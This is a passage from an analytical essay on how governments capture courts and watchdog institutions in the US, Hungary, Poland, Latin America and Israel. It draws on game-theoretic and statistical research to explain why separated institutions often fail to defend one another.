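Roberts's memorandum also complicates the obvious explanation, that the election changed his position. He voted to hear *Parrish* in the second week of October 1936, three weeks before the election, when four colleagues wanted to dispose of it on the strength of *Adkins*. He overheard one justice ask another, "What is the matter with Roberts?" A vote to hear a case is not a vote on the result, but it suggests that something had changed over the summer. *The Hughes-Roberts Visit* (Cushman, 2012) discusses one possible cause, a stay by Hughes and his wife at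 Roberts's farm after the *Tipaldo* ruling had caused a public outcry. According to notes of a 1946 interview, reported by BYU, Roberts himself said that public protest was "bound to have some effect on a man's thinking" when a question was one of degree.

The plan therefore almost certainly did not cause Roberts's vote in *Parrish*. Its influence on that spring's labor and Social Security cases is harder to rule out, because the justices heard them after the announcement. Public anger and a landslide may also have made a wavering justice expect trouble before anyone had drafted a bill. It is easier to believe that the Court's rulings affected the plan. Vladeck argues in *42. The Switch in Time That Saved Nine* that the new rulings made the plan less necessary and therefore easier for Democrats in Congress to resist.

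In any case, the switch mattered less than the vacancies that followed, because the lasting change came from new judges, as it did in Hungary and Poland. Roberts drifted back to the right, and within three terms he was the most conservative justice on a Court full of Roosevelt's appointees.

### El Salvador, Argentina and Venezuela

Nayib Bukele's party won 56 of the 84 seats in El Salvador's assembly in February 2021, exactly the two-thirds it needed to choose or dismiss senior judges without other parties' votes. On May 1, the day it first met, the new assembly dismissed all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber, the part of the Supreme Court that reviews laws. It also dismissed the attorney general, Raúl Melara, whose office was investigating the government's pandemic spending. The five judges ruled the same evening that their dismissal was unconstitutional. The assembly swore in replacements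 anyway, and police escorted them into the building.

Bukele's supporters had a legal argument. El Salvador's constitution lets two-thirds of the assembly dismiss a judge for causes set out in law, and deputies accused the judges of endangering public health by ruling against Bukele's pandemic measures, including the detention of people who broke the lockdown. But the judges got no hearing, and if the assembly can dismiss judges for rulings it dislikes, no judge is safe. The majority also had no need to hurry, because it was due to fill five of the Supreme Court's fifteen seats that summer in the ordinary way.

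On September 3, 2021, within months of Bukele securing their appointment, the new judges held that a sitting president could run for a second consecutive term. Several articles of the constitution forbid this, and one takes away the civic rights of anyone who promotes a president's re-election. In 2014 the chamber had held that a former president must wait ten years before running again. The new judges required only that Bukele step aside six months before the next term began. He did so and won about 85 percent of the vote in February 2024. In 2025 the assembly abolished the limit on re-election.

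Argentina in 1990 and Venezuela in 2004 look more like what Roosevelt wanted. Carlos Menem's government, like Roosevelt's, cited the Court's workload when it added four seats. Two of the original five justices left, so Menem had soon appointed six of the nine justices. In December 1990, the Court upheld an emergency decree that had turned bank deposits into government bonds.

In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez's legislative majority passed a law adding twelve seats to the Supreme Court a few months after the court's electoral panel sided with petitioners seeking a recall vote against him. The law also let a simple majority of the legislature annul a judge's appointment, so sitting judges could no longer count on keeping their jobs. Like Menem's expansion of Argentina's court, Venezuela's took effect at once and needed no opposition votes. It went further than Menem's because his justices had secure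 tenure.

### Dismissal without packing: American watchdogs and commissioners

A president can also weaken an institution by dismissing members and leaving their seats empty. In January 2025, four days into his second term, Donald Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, the officials who audit and investigate federal departments from within. The law let him dismiss them for almost any reason, but he had to give Congress thirty days' notice and explain each case, and he did neither. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

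Ronald Reagan set a precedent in 1981 when he dismissed all the inspectors general he had inherited, then rehired some of them. Requiring a president to give reasons makes dismissal slower and more embarrassing, but it doesn't make an auditor's job secure.

Members of independent commissions had stronger protection. Under the usual rule, a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt and upheld that rule for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Trump has dismissed dozens of such officials since January 2025, and members of at least eight agencies sued. Those who sued include Rebecca Slaughter,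 a Democrat on the FTC. Trump had not accused her of misconduct but told her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

The lower courts followed *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) and ordered her reinstatement. The Supreme Court suspended that order and, on June 29, 2026, ruled for Trump six to three. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) holds that FTC commissioners' protection against removal violates the separation of powers, and it overrules what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

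The majority's reasoning is known as the unitary executive theory. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed. No president can do this alone, so others exercise the power on the president's behalf, and a president who can't dismiss them can't be held responsible for what they do. Chief Justice John Roberts cited the first Congress, which discussed the removal of officials in 1789 when it created the first departments. In that debate, Madison argued for a "chain of dependence" from the lowest official up to the president, and from the president to the community. The modern FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies under some eighty statutes. If that is executive power, someone voters can remove should be in charge of it.

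There is a real accountability argument for letting presidents remove commissioners, and a person can hold it without wanting an unchecked president. *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, from the Pacific Legal Foundation, which argued for the ruling, objects that commissioners could make policy, prosecute and judge with no meaningful check on them. The Court's majority adds that freedom from the president often just means more dependence on Congress.

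Writing for the three dissenters, Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered that the Constitution doesn't mention the removal of these officials, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the 1935 decision in building agencies. She also quoted Madison, who thought in 1789 that the comptroller of the Treasury, an official with partly judicial duties, perhaps should not serve at the president's pleasure. Chemerinsky (2026), in *A President Unbound*, disputes the majority's premise, arguing that commissioners carry out powers that belong to Congress, which can therefore decide how independent they should be.

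Justice Neil Gorsuch, a member of the majority, agreed that the president must be able to dismiss commissioners but warned that the president now also controls the legislative and judicial powers Congress had given these agencies. He wants the courts to take those powers away from the agencies. That would address his concern, but it would also leave much regulation to a Congress that passes few laws.

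On the same day, the Court ruled by five votes to four that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could keep her post. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that she stays in office while the lower courts finish her case. Trump had accused her of mortgage fraud, which no court or agency has found. The Congressional Research Service says the decision upheld the governors' protection from removal because of the bank's distinct history, but Chemerinsky points out that Trump had conceded that Congress could protect them, and that the Court decided only that Cook was entitled to notice and a chance to respond. It is also unclear how far the main ruling reaches. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that its language was broad enough to raise doubts about the protection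 of ordinary civil servants.

Whether this is capture depends on the institution. The FTC mainly polices companies, so giving the president control of it expands executive power without disabling a check on the executive. By law, no more than three of its five commissioners can come from one party, and the dismissals left only two commissioners, both Republicans. But the next president can dismiss Trump's appointees just as easily, whereas Fidesz gave its appointees terms designed to outlast its time in government.

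Bodies that review what the executive does are different. In February 2025 Trump also dismissed Cathy Harris from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against their own dismissal. The Supreme Court said in 1935 that people who hold office at someone else's pleasure can't be relied on to stay independent of that person, which seems hard to dispute. If the new ruling covers such a board, the president can fire its members for deciding against him. A government with that power has most of what it needs to capture the board, though it would still have to appoint loyal replacements or frighten the members who remain.

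The Supreme Court itself passes the last test so far. Trump appointed three of its nine justices, all to seats that had become vacant. The Court gave him a large new power in *Slaughter*, but it ruled against him over Cook, and in *Trump v. Barbara* that year it upheld birthright citizenship, which he had tried to restrict.

Congress could still restore some protection. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum before a commission can act, or a supermajority vote that would need someone from the minority party. A quorum rule would let the Senate stop a commission from acting by refusing to confirm the president's nominees. Poland's government used a quorum rule to paralyze a court, but here the rule would work against the executive. However, a president who likes the new arrangement can veto any such law, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to restore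 a protection that it first enacted by simple majority.

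## Why separated institutions fail to defend one another

Few governments captured a court without help from officials elsewhere in the state. Hungary's president signed the new constitution, Poland's president refused to swear in three validly elected judges, and Salvadoran police escorted the replacement judges to work. Madison expected separated institutions to resist such attacks out of self-interest. For that to work, the members of each institution must want to keep its powers and must recognize an attack on another institution as a threat to their own, and the institutions must be able to stop the attack by acting together.

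*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reviews mathematical models of how elected leaders weaken democracy. In the general version, a "restrainer", such as a court or an opposition party, decides whether to oppose the leader's plan. The restrainer loses *k* by opposing the plan and *D* if the plan succeeds. Opposition stops the plan with probability *q*, so it is worthwhile when *qD* > *k*. Party loyalty reduces *D*, ambiguity makes *D* hard to estimate, and a lack of allies reduces *q*.

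### Loyalty to the party

American law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes challenged the first premise in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006). A member of Congress needs a party's nomination and its voters, and usually gains more from a successful president of the same party than from a powerful Congress. Pildes argued in a lecture that the central competition in government is between parties rather than branches, according to The Law School Magazine's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*. On this view, Congress checks a president mainly when the other party controls at least one chamber. The article caused controversy months before publication because it challenged an idea that even junior high school students know, according to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*.

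New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* supports the thesis by citing Congress's investigations of Watergate, domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and the Iran-Contra affair, all conducted while a Republican was president and Democrats controlled at least one chamber. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the parties shared power that way for twenty of the twenty-four years from 1969 to 1993. Three scandals spread at random over those years would have a better than even chance of all falling under divided government.

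The mob attack on Congress in January 2021 is a better test because it threatened the institution directly. Yet Roberts, Bunce and colleagues recount in *Global Challenges to Democracy* that most Republicans in Congress united behind Donald Trump to block his removal through impeachment.

In *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* (2023), Elinson objects that this account underestimates conflict within parties. A divided majority often fails to pass its own president's program, as when senators from Roosevelt's party helped defeat his court plan. But Elinson adds that division also weakens Congress when the president's opponents hold the majority. *Party Divisions and Separation of Powers* (2020) describes how disagreements among House Democrats delayed an impeachment inquiry against Trump for many months and narrowed the eventual charges.

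So Levinson and Pildes's thesis fits disciplined parties best, and the parties that captured courts in Hungary and Poland were disciplined. Popular leaders also have less to fear from their own parties. In a model by Hollyer, Klašnja and Titiunik, a party hesitates to remove a charismatic leader who breaks the rules, because that leader is its best hope of winning the next election.

The argument also applies outside presidential systems. Stephen Gardbaum, in an abstract on Election Law Blog, argues that party and electoral systems can make the branches of government more united or more divided than the constitution makes them. A coalition cabinet whose members can bring one another down is more divided than its constitution suggests, while Hungary's election law gave one alliance all the votes it needed.

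Judges don't run for re-election in most countries, but parties often choose them. When Hungary's Constitutional Court annulled the law that had forced older judges to retire, seven of its fifteen members dissented. A judge who shares the government's aims may see little harm in a weaker court, in which case *D* is close to zero or negative.

### Attacks that could be reforms

Members who do value their institution's powers still have to recognize a threat. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2021), which Grillo and colleagues summarize, studies this problem. In its model, a leader is either an ideologue, who wants more authority only to carry out a policy, or a closet autocrat, who also wants authority for its own sake. Voters see how large a reform the leader proposes but not which type the leader is. In one outcome, both types propose the largest reform that voters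 will accept, so voters can't infer the leader's type from the proposal.

The model's assumptions give a formula for the size of that reform. Measure reforms from 0 to 1, let *b* be the policy change that voters want, and let *a* be the probability that the leader is a closet autocrat. A leader with authority *r* changes policy by *r*. Voters then expect to lose (*r* − *b*)² + *ar*² if they keep the leader, and *b*² if they choose a challenger who changes nothing. They accept any reform up to *r* = 2*b*/(1 + *a*). If they want a change of 0.4, they accept a reform of up to 0.73 when they think the chance of an autocrat is one in ten, and up to 0.53 when they think it is one in two. Suspicion reduces the reform they accept, but they still take a considerable risk to get a policy they want. A limit strict enough to distinguish autocrats from honest leaders would also stop an honest leader from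 carrying out the policy voters prefer.

Judges and legislators deciding whether to defend another institution face much the same uncertainty. The government can add to it by moving in small steps. Suppose that opposing any measure does an institution 1 unit of harm and works half the time, and that the government's whole program would do it 10 units of harm. Opposing the whole program prevents 5 units on average, more than the harm from opposing it. If the government divides the program into ten measures that each do 1 unit of harm, opposing any one of them prevents only 0.5 units on average, so the institution lets all ten pass. It would resist the first measure if it knew the other nine were coming.

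Howell, Shepsle and Wolton argue that a restrainer may also give way because it may someday want the leader to have the extra authority. The two might agree on what to do in an emergency, so the restrainer accepts a modest increase in authority now. The next proposal then starts from that increase, and refusing it no longer restores the original limits.

Warnings from other politicians may not help much, because the people who raise the alarm may benefit from a false one. In Michael Miller's model, an opposition party has some evidence about what the government is doing and can call citizens into the streets, but it takes office if the government falls, so it is tempted to raise false alarms. Miller finds that making citizens readier to mobilize can weaken democracy, because the opposition then raises more false alarms, and a government that expects protests whatever it does is more inclined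 to grab power. In Poland, the opposition party Civic Platform had a credibility problem of this kind, because it was defending the tribunal soon after trying to fill two seats on it that it had no right to fill.

Grillo and colleagues sort these models by who restrains the leader and by whether the leader seeks a better chance of winning elections or wider powers. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* has voters restraining a leader who seeks wider powers. Howell, Shepsle and Wolton also study a leader who seeks wider powers, but one restrained by another institution, so their model is the closest to court capture. Miller's model concerns a leader trying to secure office. Results from one setting may not hold in another. In the models, polarization among voters makes election-rigging more likely, but it could make aggrandizement either more or less likely. Few researchers have tested the institutional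 models. Of the 37 empirical papers in the review, ten concern restraint by other elites, and only three of those deal with aggrandizement alone.

### Weingast's coordination game

Even institutions that value their powers and recognize the threat may fail to act, because each is too weak to win alone. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats policing rulers as a coordination problem among citizens. Rulers respect limits only when it is in their interest, which depends on whether citizens would resist together. The same reasoning applies to institutions.

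*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) uses a version of Weingast's game with a leader and two responders, A and B. In a successful attack, the victim loses 6 and the leader gains 3, because the other half is destroyed. An attack fails only if both responders challenge it, and each responder who challenges takes a loss whether or not the attack fails. If that loss is 1 and the leader attacks both responders, their gains and losses compared with no attack are as follows.

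| | B challenges | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| A challenges | A −1, B −1 | A −7, B −6 |
| A gives in | A −6, B −7 | A −6, B −6 |

If A expects B to challenge, A should challenge too and lose 1 instead of 6. If A expects B to give in, A should give in and lose 6 instead of 7. B faces the same choice. Joint resistance and joint surrender are therefore both stable, since neither responder gains by changing course alone. Both would prefer joint resistance, but A can't infer from this what B will do.

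A should challenge if the probability that B will also challenge is more than *k*/6, where *k* is what A loses by challenging. If *k* is 1, the probability has to be above about 17 percent. If the government raises *k* to 5, for instance by disciplining judges, it has to be above about 83 percent. Punishing a few people can therefore make many others wait for someone else to challenge first.

The leader can more safely attack only A and give B 1 of the 3 units. B now gains 1 by standing aside, breaks even by challenging alone, and loses 1 by joining A. B therefore stands aside whatever A does, and A, expecting this, gives in. The leader keeps only 2 units, instead of the 6 from a successful attack on both, but no longer has to fear joint resistance. In Hungary, the judges who replaced dismissed court presidents were in a position similar to B's, whether or not they approved of the dismissals.

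If the game continues, B has a reason to help A. Helping today leaves B 2 units worse off than standing aside. But suppose joint resistance now would deter the leader for good, and B would otherwise risk one later attack with no help from A. B should then help if the chance of that attack is above one in three. Weingast relied on this kind of repetition to make joint resistance possible.

But the leader can also use repetition, as Cason and Mui point out, by leaving B alone as long as B stays quiet and attacking B if it helps A. In their laboratory experiments, leaders targeted beneficiaries who had challenged them. Repeating the game reduced divide-and-conquer attacks, but leaders still chose them at least half the time. Beneficiaries resisted significantly more often when the experimenters reshuffled the labels A and B each round, so that the leader couldn't tell who had resisted before.

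Letting the responders exchange private messages also reduced attacks substantially. When an attack came, the beneficiary's announced intention was critical to getting the two responders to resist together. Secrecy seems to matter, because in Cason and Mui's *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, leaders who could read the messages used them to choose their targets. Judges who sign opinions and officials who refuse orders usually resist in the open, so a government knows whom to punish.

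A laboratory game differs greatly from a constitutional crisis, where people may lose their careers. Courts and commissions also decide as groups rather than as individuals, but this difference is a smaller reason for doubt than it might seem. When Cason and Mui replaced every individual player with a group, the rates of attack and resistance in the repeated game stayed the same.

Law can help people coordinate because everyone can see it. Dragu and Polborn (2021) apply this idea to the administrators who carry out a government's orders. If they all know roughly what human rights law forbids, and know that their colleagues know it too, each can better predict whether the others will refuse an unlawful order. The Polish prime minister weakened this kind of coordination by refusing to publish the tribunal's rulings. Everyone could still read them, but an official who followed one could no longer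 count on others to do the same.

Officials' expectations about the next government also matter. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018) argue in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law* that civil servants and police have reason to refuse unlawful orders if they expect the next government to follow the law and not enforce its predecessor's unlawful acts. They have less reason to refuse if the ruling party looks likely to stay in office or to leave loyalists in long-term posts.

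### Why voters may remove the checks themselves

If institutions don't defend one another, voters might defend them, but voters sometimes want the checks removed. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) explains how this could be rational. Checks limit what presidents can take for themselves. This helps voters, but a president who gains little from holding office is cheaper for a wealthy elite to bribe. Where the elite is well organized and inequality is high, poorer voters may prefer an unchecked president, who takes more from the state but is harder to bribe and so more likely to redistribute income.

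The argument fits Ecuador under Correa fairly well, and Ecuador is one of the paper's examples, along with Bolivia and Venezuela. It fits Hungary less well, because Fidesz never asked voters to approve the new constitution. Grillo and colleagues note that newer work has moved away from explanations based on class conflict, perhaps because people of the same class differ so much in their support for democracy.

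Some voters also think a majority is entitled to govern as it likes. The same review describes survey experiments by Grossman and three co-authors in which Americans judged a governor who had improperly appointed a judge to a state supreme court. People with this majoritarian view did not punish the governor, even one from the other party, if a majority had supported the governor. O'Donnell heard similar opinions from officials in Latin America.

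A government can even gain support by attacking checks on its power and then retreating. In a model by Grillo and Prato, voters who see a leader weaken the checks expect the worst. If the leader then pursues a milder policy than they feared, their relief can leave the leader more popular than if there had been no attack. This works only on voters who care enough about democracy to be frightened, so stronger democratic values can encourage a leader to try it.

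### The arithmetic of common control

The case for having several checking institutions is that a government is unlikely to capture them all. If it captures each of *n* institutions independently with probability *p*, it captures all of them with probability *pⁿ*. If there is also a probability *c* that one party gains control of every institution at once, as Fidesz nearly did by winning two-thirds of parliament, the probability that all of them are captured becomes *c* + (1 − *c*)*pⁿ*.

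With five institutions, *p* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.1, the chance of losing all five rises from 0.03 percent to about 10 percent. Almost all of that comes from *c*, so adding more institutions would hardly help. The second formula also raises each institution's own risk of capture from 20 percent to 28, but lowering *p* to 0.11 brings that risk back to 20 percent and still leaves about a 10 percent chance of losing all five. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a country gains more by making common control less likely than by adding another institution chosen by the same people. The same arithmetic applies to AI guardians with a single controller.

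One thing the formula leaves out is that a government rarely needs to capture every institution. If five bodies decide by majority vote whether to block a measure, capturing three is enough. If institutions depend on one another, as auditors, prosecutors and judges do, capturing one may be enough.

| Captures needed | Independent institutions | With a 10 percent chance of common control |
|---|---|---|
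| All five | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| Any three | 5.8% | 15.2% |
| Any one | 67.2% | 70.5% |

Common control makes the most difference when each institution can block the government by itself, because the government would otherwise have to capture every one of them, which is very hard. It hardly matters when capturing one institution is enough, since the system is already so fragile.

The formula also covers only a single period. If *c* is the chance that one election produces common control, the chance that at least one of five elections does is 41 percent. But the calculation leaves out recovery after a capture and any help that institutions give one another, both of which would lower the risk.

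### The order of capture

The most serious omission is that captures are seldom independent, because a government can use one captured institution against the next. Suppose a government has a 20 percent chance of capturing the first of five institutions, and each success raises its chance of capturing the next by 20 percentage points. Its chance of capturing all five, one at a time, is then 3.8 percent, which is 120 times what it would be if each capture had an independent 20 percent chance.

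The political scientist Adam Przeworski, whom Roberts and colleagues quote, wrote that political power "gives rise to increasing returns to scale". In a model he built with Zhaotian Luo, a leader gradually gains advantages that make electoral defeat less likely. Voters who prefer the leader to the alternatives may tolerate each step, then find they can no longer replace the leader.

When capturing one institution makes the next easier to capture, the order matters. Suppose a government has a 30 percent chance of capturing an independent constitutional court. Its chance of capturing the prosecution service is 20 percent while the court is independent and 80 percent once it has captured the court, because nobody can then annul the law that replaces the prosecutors. Capturing the prosecutors first raises its chance of capturing the court only to 40 percent. The government therefore has a 24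 percent chance of capturing both if it starts with the court, and an 8 percent chance if it starts with the prosecutors.

This reasoning favors starting with the institution that can declare the other attacks unlawful. Law and Justice did this in Poland, taking over the tribunal before passing its main laws on the other courts. In El Salvador, Bukele's party removed the constitutional judges and the attorney general on the same day.

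A government also has reason to start with a less conspicuous step that leads to control of the court. An independent court can strike down an attack on itself, and the public will probably notice the attack, whereas few people follow the rules of a nominating committee. Fidesz changed those rules first, and it also cut the court's jurisdiction well before it had a majority there.

Other institutions have the most allies early on, when the government's aims are least clear. By the time Hungary's constitutional judges suggested that they might review the content of amendments, Fidesz was less than four months from a majority on the court.

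## What slows or stops capture: evidence across countries

Courts sometimes survive an attack by an elected government, but judges rarely manage it alone. *How Courts Survive Democratic Backsliding* (O'Donohue 2026) compared 25 cases in which elected leaders weakened democracy. Judicial independence survived only where legislators, protesters or international institutions were ready to defend it, and it was most secure where opposition parties still had power in the legislature. Public support often encouraged judges to resist, and their rulings then drew more support.

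*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 that were becoming more democratic, down from 27. The report comes from V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden that asks thousands of scholars and country experts to rate political institutions. It counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Some of the 44 countries were already autocracies, so this is not a count of captured courts.

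### Do independent courts protect democracy?

In one of the first large statistical tests, *Testing the Effects of Independent Judiciaries on the Likelihood of Democratic Backsliding*, Gibler and Randazzo (2011) studied 163 countries from 1960 to 2000. They found that established independent courts prevented moves toward authoritarian rule, but that regimes with newly formed courts were more likely to collapse. The new courts seem unlikely to have caused this, since countries often create them just after a change of regime, when other institutions are fragile too. Still, a new court probably can't offer much protection in its first years.

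In *How democracies prevail*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) studied separately what keeps a decline in democracy from starting and what stops one before democracy breaks down. Using V-Dem's ratings for 1900 to 2019, they counted a decline when a democracy's score for electoral democracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by at least 0.1 in total. In an average year, only about one democracy in 46 began to decline. But of the 84 declines that had ended by 2019, just 19 ended with democracy still in place.

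Countries with stronger judicial limits on the executive were slightly less likely to begin a democratic decline. Once a decline had begun, they were also more likely to recover before a breakdown, and this difference was much clearer. Legislative limits had no significant association with either outcome. Richer countries were less likely to start declining but no more likely to recover, whereas having democratic neighbors mattered only once a decline was under way. Boese and her colleagues do not make firm causal claims.

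A later count by the V-Dem Institute is slightly worse, with democracy breaking down in 41 of the 49 declines since 1994 that have a known outcome. Angeloni (2024), in *How democracy survives around the world*, cites a much more hopeful figure from V-Dem research, that 70 percent of countries that backslid in the past thirty years later turned around. Both figures can be true because a country that loses its democracy and regains it a few years later is a breakdown in the first count and a turnaround in the second.

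In *What halts democratic erosion?*, Laebens and Lührmann (2021) studied three countries where democracy eroded but did not break down: Benin (2007–2012), Ecuador (2008–2010) and South Korea (2008–2016). In each, the government faced several pressures at once. Term limits or independent judges gave opponents a legal way to resist, and an economic downturn or a corruption scandal drew the public into opposing it. South Korea's president had an approval rating of 5 percent about a month before parliament impeached her.

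Case studies like these can show how a check worked but not how often it fails, because the researchers chose countries where democracy had survived. The reprieve can also be short. Benin's next president had shut out the opposition by 2019, and the referendum that extended Rafael Correa's control over Ecuador's judges came in 2011, a year after the country's electoral score stopped falling.

In *Can Courts be Bulwarks of Democracy?*, Staton, Reenock and Holsinger (2022) used a century of worldwide data and proposed an explanation of how courts can protect democracy without heroic judges. In their model, a leader takes an unusual step, such as claiming emergency powers, and supporters can't tell whether the emergency is real. A court that knows no more than the supporters do can still reduce conflict, because defying its ruling carries a penalty. Leaders become less likely to invent emergencies,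 and supporters have less reason to fight every unusual step. The drawback is that leaders sometimes hold back in a real emergency.

The model works only if judges are willing to be defied. Staton, Reenock and colleagues' 2018 summary of the book gives a formula for when judges will uphold a leader's step. Let *a* be the value judges place on ruling correctly and *c* the harm to them of being defied. If honest and dishonest leaders would both take the step, and the leader would ignore a ruling against it, judges uphold it when the chance of a real emergency is at least (*a* − *c*)/2*a*. If *a* is 1 and *c* is 0.2, the threshold is 40 percent. If *c* rises to 0.8, it falls to 10 percent, and once *c* reaches *a*, judges uphold the step however unlikely an emergency is. A government that punishes or humiliates judges for one ruling may therefore win the next case without making any demands.

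The summary also compares countries that adopted new constitutional rules between 1959 and 2008 with similar countries that did not, to test whether formal protections make judges more independent in practice. It measures the effects on a scale of independence from 0 to 1.

| New rule | Changes studied | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life terms | 7 | +0.059 | 0.031 |
| Selection procedure | 18 | −0.029 | 0.018 |
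| Grounds for removal | 9 | −0.009 | 0.015 |
| Removal procedure | 7 | +0.021 | 0.097 |
| Protected salaries | 6 | +0.010 | 0.010 |

None of these effects is statistically significant. Life terms came close to significance, and seven cases are too few to rule out a modest benefit. But the results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to make courts independent just by rewriting the constitution.

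### Why the evidence may overstate the effect of courts

A court may survive because nobody strong has attacked it. Imagine 100 countries where power is divided and 100 where one party dominates. In the first group, 80 countries have independent courts, and would-be autocrats attack democracy in 10 percent of countries. In the second group, 20 have independent courts, and attacks occur in 40 percent. Suppose that within each group attacks are equally likely with or without independent courts, and that every attack succeeds. Democracy then breaks down in 16 of the 100 countries with independent courts and in 34 of the 100 without them. Independent courts seem to cut the risk by about half, although they have no effect in this example.

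The real data don't rule this out. Staton and colleagues found highly independent courts only where politics was competitive, typically where the largest governing and opposition parties were within about 25 percentage points of each other. Boese and her colleagues' second stage is better evidence because it compares only countries where a decline has already begun, but even among those countries, some leaders are much stronger than others.

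Their result for legislatures also seems inconsistent with O'Donohue's finding that courts do best when the opposition has power in the legislature. One possible explanation is that legislatures protect democracy mainly by protecting courts. A statistical model that holds court strength constant would then miss most of legislatures' effect on democracy.

Another problem with the ratings is that V-Dem's index of judicial constraints covers both the independence of judges and whether the executive respects the constitution and court rulings. A government with no wish to attack its courts will therefore score well even if its judges are timid. Experts who rate past years also know whether democracy later collapsed, and may remember a court as weak because it did. Using the previous year's rating, as Boese and her colleagues did, doesn't remove that bias. *When Do Courts Resist?* adds that existing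 measures mix formal independence with independence in practice.

The outcome in Boese and her colleagues' study is a score for elections and political freedoms, not courts, so the finding isn't true by definition. It is reasonable to think that independent courts help, but how much they help is still unknown.

### Colombia, Israel and Brazil

Latin American courts have, with some exceptions, checked leaders who tried to concentrate power, according to Americas Quarterly's *Courts, a Last Line of Defense for Latin American Democracies*. Venezuela, Nicaragua and El Salvador are large exceptions, but Colombia is a good example of a country where courts did check a leader. In 2005 the Constitutional Court upheld a constitutional amendment that let Colombia's popular president, Álvaro Uribe, run for a second term, which he won. In 2009 Congress passed a law calling a referendum on whether he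 could run for a third.

On February 26, 2010, the court struck down that law by seven votes to two. It found that the referendum campaign had broken spending rules and that Congress had changed the question citizens had signed. It also held that a third consecutive term would replace the constitution rather than amend it, partly because a president in office for twelve years could influence appointments to many of the bodies meant to check the presidency.

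Uribe accepted the ruling. His allies also had another strong candidate, his former defense minister Juan Manuel Santos, who won the election that year. The court stopped the third term, but it might have faced much more resistance from a party with no hope of winning without its leader.

Israel's Supreme Court had weaker formal protection. Parliament has one chamber, where an ordinary majority can change most of the Basic Laws, which serve as the country's constitution. In January 2023, Benjamin Netanyahu's new coalition, with 64 of the 120 seats, announced a plan to take control of the committee that selects judges and to let parliament override the court. Hundreds of thousands of people protested, and many military reservists said they would stop volunteering for duty. On March 26, Netanyahu announced that he was dismissing his defense minister, Yoav Gallant, who had called for a pause.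 Crowds filled the streets that night, the unions went on strike the next day, and Netanyahu suspended the plan.

In July the coalition passed one part of the plan, a ban on courts reviewing whether government actions are reasonable. The court struck it down by only eight votes to seven. Two of the eight judges had already retired and had less than two weeks left to sign judgments. If the court had ruled after that deadline, the amendment would probably have survived.

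The government has since used slower methods. The justice minister held up the election of a new Supreme Court president for more than a year, then refused to recognize the judge who won. In March 2025 parliament passed a new law on selecting judges, to take effect after the next election. That August the cabinet voted to dismiss the attorney general, but the court blocked the dismissal. In November 2026, ECPS's *Dr. O'Donohue* (2026) still described Israel's constitutional crisis as ongoing. Protest and a dissenting minister stopped the fastest version of the plan in 2023, and the court stopped one later part, but the attempt continued.

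In Brazil the legislature mattered more. Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022, attacked the Supreme Court and the country's voting machines but never had a reliable majority in Congress. In August 2021 the lower house voted down his amendment to require printed ballots. Two weeks later the president of the Senate rejected his request to impeach Alexandre de Moraes, the judge who was investigating him. Bolsonaro appointed only two of the court's eleven judges. He narrowly lost the 2022 election, and in September 2025 a panel of the court sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup.

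*How to Bring Authoritarians to Justice* calls that sentence largely exceptional. It credits the judges with both resolve and caution, since they had to avoid fights with powerful members of Congress, and argues that they also needed parties, civil society and the media. But the court had opened one of its main investigations in 2019 without a request from prosecutors, and even some of Bolsonaro's critics thought it had taken on too much power.

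That worry applies well beyond Brazil. O'Donohue argues in *How Courts Undermine Democracy* (2026) that someone outside the government can also capture a court, and that such a court can endanger democracy even though it is independent of the government. According to the essay, independent judges have subverted elections and legitimized military coups.

Voters are the least certain check on the capture of courts. Engst and Gschwend ran choice experiments in nine European countries and found that respondents in all of them valued an independent judiciary. Yet voters rarely punish governments at elections for weakening courts, according to Palmieri (2026) in *Why attacking the courts can sound democratic*. Palmieri attributes this to a majoritarian idea of democracy rather than indifference. People may well value judicial independence but vote on other issues. Engst and Gschwend also expect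 polarization to strain the norm of judicial independence.

### Safeguards and their costs

Staggered terms prevent a government from appointing a majority of a court after winning one election. If *N* judges serve *T* years each and their terms are evenly spaced, a government in office for *t* years fills *Nt*/*T* seats, which is a majority once *t* exceeds *T*/2. With nine-year terms that takes about five years, so the government usually has to win a second election. The terms must be evenly spaced for this to work, as Poland's five vacancies in late 2015 showed.

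Staggered appointments may leave a newly elected government facing a hostile court for years, which was Roosevelt's complaint. They also protect judges on a captured court, and they are useless against a government that dismisses judges, as El Salvador's did.

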